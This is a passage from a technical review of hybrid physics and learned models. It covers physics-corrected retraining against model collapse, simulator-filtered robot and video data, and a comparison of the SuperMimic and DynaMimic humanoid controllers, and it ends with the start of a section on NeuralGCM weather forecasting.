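where $\tau$ is the error that each round adds because the data are finite and the training imperfect. The factor $\rho$ grows with the proportion of generated data. If the model can represent the real distribution exactly, $\rho = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. The formula has the same form as the bound on rollout error, with $\rho/(1+\gamma)$ in place of $L$ and $\tau$ in place of $e$.

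With $\lambda = 0.4$, $\rho$ is 0.67. After five rounds, 13% of the starting error remains without correction and 0.4% with $\gamma = 1$. The first term settles at $3\tau$ without correction and $1.5\tau$ with $\gamma = 1$. Even an unlimited correction leaves an error of $\tau$, because the real dataset is finite.

The theorem generalises the stability result by Bertrand and colleagues and still requires a good first model and enough real data in every round. In the simple case above, $\lambda$ must stay below 0.5 without correction, below 0.67 with $\gamma = 1$, and below 1 however strong the correction is. Gillman and colleagues conjecture that a corrected loop stays stable with worse starting models and more generated data than their proof covers.

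The strongest assumption is that the correction moves samples towards the best attainable model. Nobody has that model, and retraining would be unnecessary if they did. A physics simulator moves samples towards physically possible motions, which is a different target. In an appendix, Gillman and colleagues show that correcting examples one at a time is equivalent to the formula above if the corrected set as a whole has the distribution of the mixture. They verify this condition for Gaussians, but not for a simulator.

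### Fifty rounds of human motion

They then tested a real simulator on a diffusion model that turns a text prompt, such as a request to crawl across the floor, into a sequence of skeleton poses. They corrected the poses with Universal Humanoid Control, an existing imitation policy that runs in MuJoCo. The policy couldn't handle objects, so they removed motions that involved chairs.

The full training set had 2,794 real motions, and the team also drew small sets of 64, 128 and 256 to make collapse more likely. Over 50 rounds, they compared three models: one trained on real and uncorrected generated motions, one trained on real and corrected generated motions, and a baseline that kept training only on real motions. They added up to as many generated motions as real ones for the small sets, but only up to 25% as many for the full set, partly to save computation.

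With 64 real motions and as many generated ones, the uncorrected model collapsed. The distribution of its motions moved further from that of the real ones each round, and the motions stopped getting better at matching the prompts. In some, the figure slid sideways for no reason or pushed a leg through the floor. The corrected model stayed stable and improved. With the full set, the uncorrected model deteriorated much less, so the correction had less to fix. Runs with three more random seeds gave the same ranking, although the corrected model was less steady at 100% generated data than at lower shares.

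After many rounds, the corrected loops roughly matched the baseline trained only on real motions. So the simulator prevented the damage from generated data, but adding that data didn't make the model clearly better. Gillman and colleagues leave open when such a loop can beat real data alone. The correction probably brought in knowledge of human movement as well as physics, because imitation policies are normally trained on recordings of people.

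### A corrector that learns along with the generator

Generated data are more useful when they cover situations missing from the recordings. *PARC* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts with 14 minutes of recorded parkour, including vaults, climbs and jumps, mostly on simple obstacles. A diffusion model proposes motions for new terrain, and a tracking controller learns to perform them in simulation. The motions it completes join the dataset, and both the generator and the controller continue training on the larger set. If the simulated character fails partway through a motion, the program retries from later starting points and keeps the earliest one from which the character reaches the end.

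The team ran this for about a month on one graphics card and tested each generator on 100 new terrains. To isolate the effect of the simulator, they also trained a second-round generator on motions that had passed a selection for terrain errors but had not gone through the simulator. Lower is better in every column:

| Generator | Distance from target at the end | Overlap with terrain | Contact error | Frames with abrupt jerks |
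|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, initial data only | 1.91 | 2,093 | 114 | 10.7% |
| Round 2, no simulator | 1.57 | 547 | 17.4 | 18.7% |
| Round 2, with simulator | 1.59 | 706 | 9.8 | 4.4% |
| Round 4, with simulator | 0.60 | 180 | 9.8 | 2.7% |

In the second round, the simulator improved contact and smoothness. Without it, characters changed direction in mid-jump. The simulator made no difference to how close characters came to their targets, and the uncorrected generator's characters overlapped the terrain less.

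The dataset will also lack motions that a person could manage but the controller can't, such as some jumps. The controller completed 27% of generated test motions in the first round and 68% in the fourth. Xu and colleagues also note that unnatural behaviour can still develop, since a motion can look odd without breaking physical laws. All the tests used simulated characters.

### Replaying the actions behind a generated video

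A video has no joint angles or forces to correct, so the check must first recover the robot's actions. *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates the action between successive images.

The method first reconstructs a scene in a simulator from a few photographs of the real objects. A language model then writes scripts that solve the task in the simulator, producing 100 to 150 simulated recordings per task. The recordings are used to adapt NVIDIA's Cosmos video model and an inverse dynamics model to the robot. The video model then generates new attempts from realistic starting images, the inverse dynamics model infers the actions from the videos, and the simulator replays those actions. Only attempts that complete the task in the replay enter the policy's training set. One rejected video showed a successful grasp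 even though the gripper was in the wrong place.

The team trained two kinds of policy, Diffusion Policy and $\pi_{0.5}$, and ran each 20 times per task on a real robot arm. The seven tasks included pressing a button, sweeping up rubbish and slicing a sausage. The average success rates were:

| Training data per task | Diffusion Policy | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator recordings only | 4% | 9% |
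| 5 human demonstrations | 9% | 14% |
| 50 generated attempts that passed the replay | 43% | 55% |
| 50 human demonstrations | 54% | 64% |
| A few human demonstrations plus 50 generated attempts | 53% | 66% |

Simulator recordings alone failed mainly because simulated images don't look like real ones. The video model supplied realistic images, and the simulator filtered out attempts that would not have worked. The generated data were still less useful than the same number of human demonstrations, but adding a few human demonstrations eliminated the difference.

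In settings with new backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 49% of the time when trained on generated data and 16% when trained on human demonstrations. The generated data did better because an image editor had varied the backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting in its starting images, while the 50 human demonstrations all came from one setting.

Jiang and colleagues also measured the harm from training on rejected attempts. When a fifth of the training attempts had failed the replay, the average for $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 55% to 42%, and when half had failed, it fell to 24%. Diffusion Policy dropped from 43% to 33% and then 21%. Some of this decline may be due to having fewer good attempts. How much a filter helps in practice also depends on how often the generator fails.

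A replay can complete the task even when the actions don't match the video. For example, the video may show the gripper approaching from the left while the recovered actions bring it in from the right. The policy then learns to pair those images with the wrong movement. To detect such mismatches, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCurate*, replay the recovered actions in a simulator, render the robot's movement, and use a small classifier to judge whether it matches the generated video. The classifier learns from real recordings paired either with their own replay or with a replay from another moment or another recording.

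In a simulated benchmark of 24 tabletop tasks, policies trained first on unfiltered generated data and then on 300 demonstrations succeeded 22.7% of the time. Filtering the generated data raised this to 29.3%, even though it left fewer examples. With 1,000 demonstrations, the success rates were nearly equal, at 34.0% without filtering and 34.6% with it. Filtering therefore seems to matter most when demonstrations are scarce.

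### Letting the simulator supply the motion

The simulator can also run first and produce the motion, with the video model only making it look real. In *PhysLoop* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a request, such as a glass falling off a table, into a specification and a simulation program, which runs mainly in the game engine Unreal. The language model then checks the result against the specification. Next, a video model redraws the simulated footage realistically, and a further check tests whether this changed the motion. When a check fails, the language model revises the stage responsible.

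Human raters judged that PhysLoop fulfilled 85% of 100 requests, compared with 80% for the simulated footage without redrawing and 73% for the video model alone. For repairing physical errors in existing videos, PhysLoop received 86% passing votes and the video model alone 19%. Raters scored PhysLoop lower on appearance, at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the video model alone.

Chen and colleagues used the system to build a dataset of 100,000 accepted videos of 2,500 events. When people reviewed a sample, 83% of their judgments confirmed that the video was physically consistent and kept the simulated motion, so the automatic checks evidently let some errors through. The team has not yet trained a video model on the dataset, so it is unknown whether this would improve the model.

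### Lawful samples and a realistic distribution

A simulator tests whether each generated example obeys the simulator's equations. Even if every example passes, the dataset can still misrepresent the world, either because the equations contain a wrong number or because the examples are mixed in the wrong proportions.

Suppose the simulator's friction coefficient is 0.20 and the real table's is 0.25. The generator was trained on real slides released at 1 m/s, so its slides correctly average 20.4 cm, with a spread of 2 cm. The simulator predicts 25.5 cm, and the filter accepts slides that end within 3 cm of that. In the first round it keeps about one slide in seven, all longer than the real average. Refitting the generator's average to the kept slides after each round, with the spread unchanged, raises it to 23.5 cm after one round, 24.5 cm after two and 25.3 cm after five, so the filter makes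 an accurate model wrong. A repair that recomputes each slide with the simulator would do the same in a single round. Every slide in the final dataset still slows down steadily and stops, as the friction law requires, even though the distances are wrong.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that if a model retrains only on generated data that a checker accepts, its parameters converge to the centre of the range of values the checker assumes. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final values. Early rounds of retraining can still improve the model, because the checker removes random errors before its bias takes over.

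In their experiment on handwritten digits, a generator trained on only 500 real images improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining until it came close to one trained on all 60,000. But the checker had been trained on 60,000 real images, so it supplied information that the generator lacked. Checkers trained on fewer images brought smaller gains, and the weakest made the generator worse. For a physics simulator, correct physical parameters are the equivalent of those images.

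Keeping real data in the training set limits the damage. If half of each round's training slides are real, the average slide in the friction example settles at about 22.2 cm, which is 1.8 cm too long instead of 5.1 cm.

Generated data can have the correct friction coefficient and still not cover the conditions a robot will meet. Suppose a thousand generated slides have exactly the right friction but are all released at 1 m/s, while the robot will release blocks at anything from 0.5 to 2 m/s. Each slide passes because the simulator checks them one at a time, but a network trained on them may still fail at 2 m/s. A filter cannot add the missing speeds because it only removes examples. A repair that keeps each release speed cannot add them either. The ideal correction in the theorem by Gillman and colleagues differs from a simulator mainly in that it could add them, since it draws a share $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$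 of its examples from the best model, with all of that model's variety.

Filtering can also make the generated data less varied. Suppose half of the generated slides are slow and half are fast, and 90% of the slow ones pass but only 30% of the fast ones, because fast slides are harder to generate. After one round, 75% of the surviving slides are slow. If each new generator reproduces the surviving mixture and the pass rates stay the same, slow slides make up 90% of the survivors after the second round and 96% after the third. Yi and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Their checker rejected more of the digits that were harder to generate, so they had to filter each digit separately to keep the easy ones from dominating the data.

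Choosing examples by a score has a similar effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a model retrained only on its highest-scoring output converges to the examples with the maximum score. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting scores so that no single score determines which examples are kept. For physical data, an engineer could instead compare the whole generated set with recordings, for example by plotting the release speeds of both, and generate more of whatever is missing. The PhysLoop dataset gets broad coverage by systematically varying settings such as mass and speed, but its designers chose how often each value appears rather than matching real-world frequencies.

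### Checking the simulator against the robot

A simulator with the wrong friction coefficient needs correcting before it can correct generated data. *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) corrects its simulator while the robot works. A language model uses the robot's camera images to write a digital twin, a simulation of the scene in front of the robot. It plans a short movement in the twin, the robot carries it out, and the system compares the measured result with the prediction. The language model can then propose new values for the twin's parameters.

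The program accepts a proposal only if replaying the latest movement with the new values doesn't make any measured error noticeably worse. In symbols, for each measured quantity $i$,

$$e_i(\text{revised twin}) \le e_i(\text{current twin}) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $e_i$ is the gap between measurement and replay and $\varepsilon_i$ is a tolerance based on the accuracy of the sensors. The measurements include the path of the arm, how far the gripper closed, and the depth images.

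In one test, a two-armed robot tried to lift a slice of bread from a rack. In the twin, the bread rose with the gripper, but the real bread stayed where it was. The language model proposed reducing the bread's thickness from 20 to 12 mm, and in the replay the simulated bread slipped too. The depth error fell from 201 to 11 mm and the error in gripper closure fell by about half, so the program accepted the change. It had rejected an earlier proposal for the thickness because that proposal increased an error.

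The check can accept a wrong value. If the true friction coefficient is 0.25 and the twin uses 0.20, the real block stops at 20.4 cm and the replay error is 5.1 cm. Changing the twin's coefficient to 0.30 gives a slide of 17.0 cm and reduces the error to 3.4 cm, so the program would accept the change. The test also covers only the latest movement, so it can accept a change that worsens the match with earlier ones. Wen and Wang acknowledge both limits. They report a few episodes with towels and a toaster and have not yet compared the system systematically with alternatives.

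The failed lift couldn't reveal the friction, just as a free slide can't reveal a block's mass. The replay was the same for every friction coefficient, so the language model left the coefficient unchanged. Wen and Wang prove a condition for choosing a more informative movement. If the predictions from two candidate values differ by more than twice the tolerance, the measurement must rule out at least one of them. With a tolerance of 1 cm, a push that releases the block at 0.5 m/s may not separate coefficients of 0.20 and 0.25, because the predicted slides are 6.4 and 5.1 cm. At 1 m/s the predictions are 25.5 and 20.4 cm, so one slide is enough to separate them.

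## Training a humanoid controller with and without known mechanics

Comparisons between hybrid and data-driven models often change the data, the task and the training method at once. Comparing two systems from late 2026 comes closer to a controlled test. SuperMimic trains a humanoid robot's controller inside a plain neural network. DynaMimic keeps SuperMimic's training loop but replaces the network with a hybrid that solves the robot's equations of motion.

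### One training loop, two world models

Both systems learn motion tracking, in which a robot imitates recordings of people walking, dancing or getting up from the floor. Software first converts each recording to the robot's proportions. 50 times a second, the policy takes the robot's last ten sensor readings and the next ten frames of the recording, and outputs a target angle for each of 29 joints. A simple controller at each joint turns the target into a torque.

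The reward at each step depends on how closely the body matches the recording. The normalised return is a motion's total reward divided by the highest possible total. A return of 1 means perfect tracking. A robot that falls halfway through a motion earns nothing for the second half.

Training repeats three steps:

1. In a physics engine, 4,096 simulated robots follow the current policy, and a buffer keeps the latest 1,000 steps from each.
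2. The world model learns from short windows in the buffer by multi-step training, over eight steps in SuperMimic and seven in DynaMimic.
3. Starting from states in the buffer, the policy runs for 32 steps (0.64 seconds) inside the world model. The program differentiates the imagined reward through those steps to improve the policy, and a critic estimates the reward beyond them, as in SHAC.

*SuperTrack* (Fussell, Bergamin and Holden, 2021) had already used this loop for animated characters, with the same window lengths of 8 and 32 steps but without the critic. SuperMimic's world model is a network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units. It predicts the next state from the current state, the action and a few settings that the simulator varies between episodes, such as the friction coefficient. Liao and colleagues knew the engine's equations but wanted a model that works with any engine,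 including one that can't supply derivatives.

### What the plain network achieved

The benchmark for SuperMimic was SONIC (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a tracker trained with PPO on 128 GPUs for seven days. SuperMimic passed the return of SONIC's released policy within three hours on one GPU. On 129,514 motions, SuperMimic failed 25, while SONIC failed 179, including all 44 flips and all 22 side rolls. After 9.8 hours on two GPUs, SuperMimic failed none.

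That is a ratio of about 7,200 in GPU-hours. SuperMimic used a GPU up to 5.5 times faster and trained on 2.3 times less motion, but adjusting fully for both still leaves a ratio of nearly 600. The failure counts need more careful interpretation because the team applied SuperMimic's rule for ending an episode and both policies had trained on the test motions.

Dang and Edelkamp (2026), in *Trust What Repeats*, later rebuilt SuperMimic and held 353 motions out of training. After about two and a half hours of training on one GPU, the policy's average return was 0.949 on the unseen motions and 0.962 on the training motions, so it had not simply memorised the training motions.

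SONIC also used more compute than PPO strictly needs. *SONIC-K1* (Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim, 2026) applied SONIC's recipe to a smaller robot, using 9,991 clips. After 135 hours on one shared GPU, the policy tracked 97.4% of held-out clips in simulation.

Liao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on LAFAN1, a public set of long and varied motions, with the same reward and network sizes for both methods. SuperMimic reached a return of 0.82 in 1.2 hours on one GPU. PPO in the physics engine had reached 0.72 after 18 hours on eight GPUs, which is 120 times as many GPU-hours.

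They attributed the saving to the network's speed, its derivatives and its accuracy, which held up as the motion library grew. Because of the derivatives, training the policy took about 64 times fewer imagined steps than training with PPO in the same kind of model.

The network's error over eight steps stayed between 0.007 and 0.011, in units scaled by a fixed nominal error, for motion libraries ranging from 1 to 264 hours. Every motion involves the same body and floor, so a larger library mostly gives the network more examples of the same dynamics.

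Liao and colleagues also state that the model stays stable over indefinitely long rollouts because it learns to correct its errors by training on its own predictions, but they report no measurement of this. Evidence from other work covers about 1.5 seconds. In Dang and Edelkamp's version, the imagined return over 64 steps (1.3 seconds) came within 1% of the simulator's. *SuperDyno*, an earlier tracker with a plain network, reports an average joint error below 6.6 cm after 1.5 seconds. Fussell and colleagues found that their model had difficulty keeping the character's joints together beyond 64 frames, about one second.

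A stable rollout can still be wrong if the network produces plausible poses for a motion that the real robot would not make. SuperMimic doesn't depend on the claim, since the policy uses only 32 steps at a time. Raising the number of steps from 64 to 128 made training take nearly three times as long to reach the target return, and the final return was lower.

### How DynaMimic computes a step

A plain network has to learn that the same joint movement has different effects in different situations. When a robot lying on the floor extends its elbow, its torso rises if its palm is planted, but only the arm moves if the palm is in the air. The same equations govern how the body responds to forces in both cases, so Xing and colleagues have the network predict only the forces.

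The learned model predicts the force and moment on each of the 15 body parts separately for the four 5-millisecond intervals of each 20-millisecond control step, so it can represent a hand making contact partway through the step. It also predicts a residual force with 35 entries, 29 for the joints and six that push or turn the pelvis.

The network's raw outputs can be any numbers. A fixed final layer converts them into forces that level ground could exert. For one body part, let $u_z$ be the raw output for the vertical force and $u_{xy}$ the pair of raw outputs for the horizontal force, with length $\rho$. Then

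$$F_z = mg\,\log\left(1 + e^{\,u_z - 2}\right), \qquad F_{xy} = \mu F_z\,\frac{\tanh\rho}{\rho}\,u_{xy}$$

where $mg$ is the robot's weight and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. The logarithm is positive for every $u_z$, so the ground can push but never pull. The function $\tanh$ stays below 1, so the horizontal force is always smaller than $\mu F_z$, the friction limit.

For a robot that weighs 350 N on a floor with $\mu = 0.5$, a raw output of $u_z = 2$ gives a vertical force $F_z$ of 243 N and a friction limit of 121 N. Raw horizontal outputs of $(0.3, 0.4)$ then give a sideways force of 56 N. Outputs ten times as large give 121 N in the same direction, the maximum at this vertical force. If $u_z$ drops to $-4$, the vertical force is 0.9 N and the friction limit is less than 0.5 N. The layer similarly limits the moment in proportion to $F_z$ and the size of the body part.

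The rest of the step is ordinary mechanics. The model adds up the forces on the joints and pelvis:

$$\tau_{\text{tot}} = \tau_{\text{act}} + \tau_{\text{pass}} + \sum_b J_b^\top \lambda_b + \tau_{\text{res}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{act}}$ comes from the motors, $\tau_{\text{pass}}$ from effects such as joint damping, and $\tau_{\text{res}}$ from the network's residual. Each $\lambda_b$ is the predicted force and moment on one body part, and the matrix $J_b^\top$ converts these into their effect on every joint. For example, if the floor pushes up on a palm with 100 N and the elbow is 25 cm away horizontally, the push exerts 25 N·m about the elbow. The matrix also gives the effect on the shoulder, the waist and the pelvis.

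The model then solves for the new velocity and moves the body:

$$(M + \Delta B)(\nu' - \nu) = \Delta\,(\tau_{\text{tot}} - h), \qquad Q' = Q \oplus \Delta\,\nu'$$

$Q$ contains the pelvis position and orientation and the joint angles, and $\nu$ contains the velocities. $M$ is the mass matrix, and $h$ covers gravity and the forces from rotation. The time step $\Delta$ is 10 milliseconds, so the model applies the update twice per control step. The matrix $B$ accounts for damping forces that change during the step. $\oplus$ is addition, except that orientations combine as rotations. For the sliding block, the update reduces to $v' = v + \Delta F/m$ and $x' = x + \Delta v'$.

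Because the state consists of joint angles, the limbs can't separate as they did in SuperTrack. But the layer doesn't make the force on a raised hand exactly zero, so the network has to learn that from the contact forces the simulator recorded. The six pelvis entries of the residual could also hold the robot up with no floor contact, and only a penalty with a weight of 0.001 discourages this.

The layer also assumes that the surface normal is vertical, which is true only on level surfaces. On a 20-degree slope with $\mu = 0.5$, the ground can push a foot horizontally uphill with at most 0.12 times the vertical force, while the formula allows 0.5. If a robot leans a hand on a wall, the layer gives it no sideways support unless the wall also pushes the hand upwards. The residual has to correct these errors.

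*Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) describes an earlier humanoid model that also combines the equations of motion with a network. The network predicts the sum of the contact and friction effects on the joints, so the ground force cannot be limited separately.

### The comparison

Xing and colleagues trained both systems on LAFAN1 and on two sets of motions over obstacles, A3 Parkour (22 vaults and climbs over boxes) and GRAIL (9,736 clips on kerbs, slopes and stairs). For the obstacle sets, both the policy and the world model received a map of ground heights around the robot. Position error is the average distance between the robot's body parts and their positions in the recording. Prediction error is the world model's error over seven steps.

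| Test set | Return, SuperMimic | Return, DynaMimic | Position error, SuperMimic | Position error, DynaMimic | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFAN1, 60 full motions | 0.826 | 0.830 | 1,284 mm | 1,045 mm | −14% |
| LAFAN1, 18 hard intervals | 0.782 | 0.812 | 607 mm | 513 mm | −43% |
| A3 Parkour | 0.907 | 0.919 | 66 mm | 56 mm | −43% |
| GRAIL | 0.848 | 0.860 | 142 mm | 127 mm | −4% |

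The paper's headline result is an 18.6% fall in position error on the full motions, but the return barely changed. The two measures differ because the robot drifts from the recorded path over motions lasting 102 to 306 seconds, and the policy does not observe how far it has strayed. Both robots completed all 60 motions but ended up more than a metre off on average. The position error relative to the pelvis, which excludes this drift, fell only from 41.5 to 39.6 mm.

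The reward also barely penalizes drift. In Liao and colleagues' version, the pelvis position term makes up a tenth of the maximum reward and is practically zero once the robot is a metre away. DynaMimic's reward seems to follow the same pattern. So the 24 cm improvement is a real reduction in drift, but the reward gave neither policy much incentive to achieve it.

The gain is more convincing on the 18 hard intervals. The simulated robot starts each one in the right place, and DynaMimic lowered the pelvis-relative error from 61.5 to 49.4 mm.

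The equations should help most when the robot touches the ground with more than its feet. To test this, the team cut LAFAN1 into 1,307 segments of up to ten seconds and grouped them by type of contact and by intensity of motion:

| Segments | Return, SuperMimic | Return, DynaMimic | Position error, SuperMimic | Position error, DynaMimic | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet only, lower intensity | 0.922 | 0.924 | 173 mm | 161 mm | −8% |
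| Feet only, higher intensity | 0.841 | 0.845 | 315 mm | 293 mm | −12% |
| Other contact, lower intensity | 0.842 | 0.850 | 178 mm | 183 mm | −8% |
| Other contact, higher intensity | 0.788 | 0.801 | 272 mm | 253 mm | −23% |

The return improved in every group, and the gain was about five times larger for intense motions with hands, knees or torso on the ground than for gentle motions on the feet. A model of contact forces ought to produce this pattern. But position error rose by 6 mm in gentle motions with hands, knees or torso on the ground. Even DynaMimic's prediction error was four to seven times higher in motions with these contacts than in motions of the same intensity with only the feet on the ground.

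On the obstacle sets, the height map helped far more than the equations. On A3 Parkour, the height map raised SuperMimic's return from 0.673 to 0.907, and the equations added another 0.012. Without information about where the box is, a world model can't predict when a hand will touch it, however good its mechanics.

### Reading the ablation

DynaMimic differs from SuperMimic in more than the equations. Its network also receives the height, position and velocity of each of the 15 body parts, which help to show whether a hand is bearing weight. Xing and colleagues therefore gave SuperMimic the same inputs and then removed parts of DynaMimic one at a time, using the ten-second segments:

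| Model | Return | Position error | Prediction error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperMimic with body-part inputs | 0.862 | 259 mm | 7.5 |
| DynaMimic without body-part inputs | 0.863 | 244 mm | 9.7 |
| DynaMimic without the equations of motion | 0.851 | 278 mm | 11.7 |
| DynaMimic without training on contact forces | 0.867 | 249 mm | 7.4 |
| DynaMimic, complete | 0.869 | 241 mm | 7.4 |

Removing the equations hurts performance most, and Xing and colleagues conclude that the equations contribute most. But the model without them also does worse than SuperMimic, which has the same inputs and no physics at all. Compared with SuperMimic, the complete model improves return by 0.007 and position error by 18 mm.

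With the same inputs, the two models also predict almost equally well, with errors of 7.49 and 7.37. Much of DynaMimic's better prediction in the earlier tables may therefore come from having the positions of the hands and knees as inputs. These positions are also a form of known mechanics, because the program computes them from the robot's geometry, but a plain network can use them just as well.

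DynaMimic's prediction error without these inputs was about 30% higher than SuperMimic's with them, yet DynaMimic's policy earned a slightly higher return and had a lower position error. Each model's prediction error was measured on motions from its own policy, so the two prediction errors are not strictly comparable. Still, more accurate prediction evidently doesn't guarantee a better policy.

Training on recorded contact forces added only 0.001 to the return. This is useful because a real robot has no sensors that measure the force on each part of its body.

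### How much of the gain could be chance

Xing and colleagues trained one policy per method and dataset and report no repeated runs with different random seeds. Liao and colleagues say they ran several seeds for SuperMimic and found training very stable, but they do not show the variation between seeds.

Dang and Edelkamp ran SuperMimic three times on 40 LAFAN1 clips and scored 0.841, 0.843 and 0.837, a spread of 0.005. They averaged the policy's weights over many updates, which removes some of the noise. DynaMimic's gain on the full LAFAN1 motions is 0.0045, no larger than that spread, and its gain in the ablation is only slightly larger.

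The group errors are also inconsistent with the overall errors. If half of the segments are higher intensity, the weighted average of DynaMimic's four group errors is at most 238 mm, but the ablation gives 241 mm for what should be the same model on the same segments. The two tables may come from different runs.

DynaMimic did better on all three datasets, each with its own pair of training runs, though this would happen one time in eight if the two methods were equally good. Its gain of 0.03 on the hard intervals is well above the spread between seeds on the whole set, but there are only 18 of these intervals. Most likely, the equations help a little overall and noticeably in difficult contact.

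Changes to the training method have brought larger gains on LAFAN1 than adding the equations did. Dang and Edelkamp kept the plain network and raised the return from 0.840 to 0.872, mainly by limiting the influence of unusual rollouts. They had found that about 0.5% of imagined rollouts supplied 22% of the total gradient size. To check whether those gradients were right, they put simulated robots into recorded states, shifted the actions along the network's gradient, and measured the actual change in return.

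For rollouts with gradients smaller than the median, the change in the simulator was about 95% of the predicted change. This fell to 45% for gradients between 3 and 10 times the median, and to almost zero above 30 times. The method therefore caps each rollout's gradient at ten times the median. It also starts more episodes in the parts of motions where the model predicts the policy will do badly, which accounts for most of the improvement on the hardest clips.

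At the other extreme from SuperMimic, *∇Mimic* uses no learned world model and instead differentiates the full contact simulation of the robot. It reached 0.929 on LAFAN1, where SuperMimic's released code levelled off at 0.838 in the same physics. InstantTrack, a tracker that uses a learned world model, reached 0.890.

The exact equations needed special handling because the simulator's derivative can grow almost without limit when the robot's feet nearly touch, and a single rollout could then outweigh thousands of others. *∇Mimic* clips such samples, which leaves the rest usable. Along the same trajectories, the simulator's gradients mostly agreed with a plain network's (the median cosine was about 0.9) and diverged only in the samples with the largest gradients.

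This suggests why DynaMimic's design might suit policy training better than we would expect from its prediction error. It solves the smooth equations for the body's motion and uses a network with bounded derivatives to predict the contact forces. This is a guess, because Xing and colleagues did not compare DynaMimic's gradients with the simulator's.

### Fresh data from a simulator in every round

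In both systems, the world model trains only on targets from the physics engine, and new simulator steps keep replacing the oldest ones in the buffer. The model's own rollouts train only the policy and the critic, so model collapse from learning on its own output can't start.

The fresh data also limit model exploitation. If the policy exploits an error in the world model, the simulated robots perform the same movement in the next round, and the world model learns the movement's true outcome. RWM-U had only a fixed set of recordings, so it needed an uncertainty penalty instead.

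Neither system therefore shows whether physical constraints can stop a self-training model from drifting. Testing this would require switching off the simulator after the first round, retraining each model on its own rollouts, and checking whether DynaMimic stays accurate for longer than SuperMimic.

The comparison also gives both models unusually favorable conditions. DynaMimic's equations are almost exact because they contain the same masses and geometry as the physics engine used to evaluate it. SuperMimic's network gets as many examples as it needs, since 4,096 robots produce more than 200,000 steps per second of simulated time. On a real robot, the equations would be less accurate and the data far scarcer. The *Contact-UAN* test with a stand-in robot, in which the hybrid did far better than the data-driven model, is closer to those conditions.

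Both world models also inherit the engine's errors, which Liao and colleagues list as a limitation. Both teams showed their policies working on physical humanoids but did not compare the two methods there.

SONIC-K1, which has no world model, shows how large such an error can be. Kolesnichenko and colleagues trained its first version in a simulator that let the knee motors exert 112 N·m and applied commands without delay. The real robot's knee motors were limited to 40 N·m, and its legs shook on steps and turns. In a simulation with the real limits and a 40-millisecond delay, the policy tracked 76.7% of held-out clips. After nine more hours of training under those conditions, it tracked 96.6%, and the shaking largely stopped.

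## Weather and climate models as a long-run test

SuperMimic and DynaMimic run their world models for 0.64 seconds before restarting from a simulator state. A 40-year climate run with hourly steps feeds the model its own predictions about 350,000 times, so errors too small to matter in a robot's rollout have time to build up.

The line between known and unknown physics is also unusually clear in the atmosphere. The equations for how air moves, warms and carries moisture are well established, but no computer can solve them for the whole planet in enough detail. Global models often use grid cells 100 km wide or more, while clouds and turbulence are far smaller. Traditional models approximate these small processes with hand-tuned formulas, which a neural network could replace.

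Training data are plentiful. ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reconstructs the weather since 1940 by combining past observations with a physics-based forecast model. Even purely data-driven models therefore depend on physical modelling for their training data, as Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*.

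Weather is chaotic, so nobody expects a 40-year run to get a particular day right. Researchers judge a long run by its averages, as in molecular simulation, and by its trends. They compare only the first days with the observed weather.

In most of the long runs, the model receives observed sea surface temperature and sea ice throughout, so the runs are not fully closed-loop. These observations cover a large share of the planet, since about 70% of its surface is ocean.

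### A solver for the wind and a network for each column

NeuralGCM, from Google, is the best-known hybrid. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, built it from a differentiable solver and a network that together give the rate of change of the atmosphere:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = G(x) + N(x, F, z)$$

The state $x$ holds seven quantities at each grid point: two for the wind, the temperature, the surface pressure, and the amounts of water vapour, cloud ice and cloud liquid. The solver $G$, called the dynamical core, computes the large-scale flow. The network $N$ models the remaining processes, including clouds, sunlight and heat radiation, rain and small-scale turbulence. $F$ stands for the outside inputs (incoming sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice), and $z$ is random noise that the ensemble version uses to produce many different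 forecasts.

The network processes one vertical column of air at a time, using the same weights for every column, much as RAFL applies one small network at every point of a silicone beam. Only the solver can move heat or moisture between columns. But the network outputs rates of change directly, like a correction to the block's acceleration, so its structure doesn't prevent it from creating heat or water inside a column.

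Researchers building earlier hybrids usually trained the network separately and then inserted it into an existing climate model, which often made the model unstable. Kochkov and colleagues instead trained the network through the solver, on rollouts that they lengthened from 6 hours to as long as 5 days. They had to start with short rollouts because the model couldn't predict several days ahead early in training.

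Because squared error favours the average outcome, it would have blurred any storm whose exact position was uncertain. For the single-forecast version, the team therefore ignored progressively more fine detail at longer lead times and added a term that rewards the right amount of detail at each scale. The ensemble version trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an outcome $y$, it is

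$$\text{CRPS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y|\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|$$

If the temperature turns out to be 20 °C, a pair of forecasts of 19 and 21 °C scores 0, while a pair of forecasts that are both 21 °C scores 1. Over many days, forecasts that vary as much as the weather does get the lowest average score.

### The first two weeks

Kochkov and colleagues tested forecasts for 2020, a year held out of training. Over the first one to three days, GraphCast, a data-driven model from Google DeepMind, and the highest-resolution version of NeuralGCM had the lowest errors, with small differences between variables. Over 15 days, NeuralGCM's ensemble scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on almost every variable and lead time.

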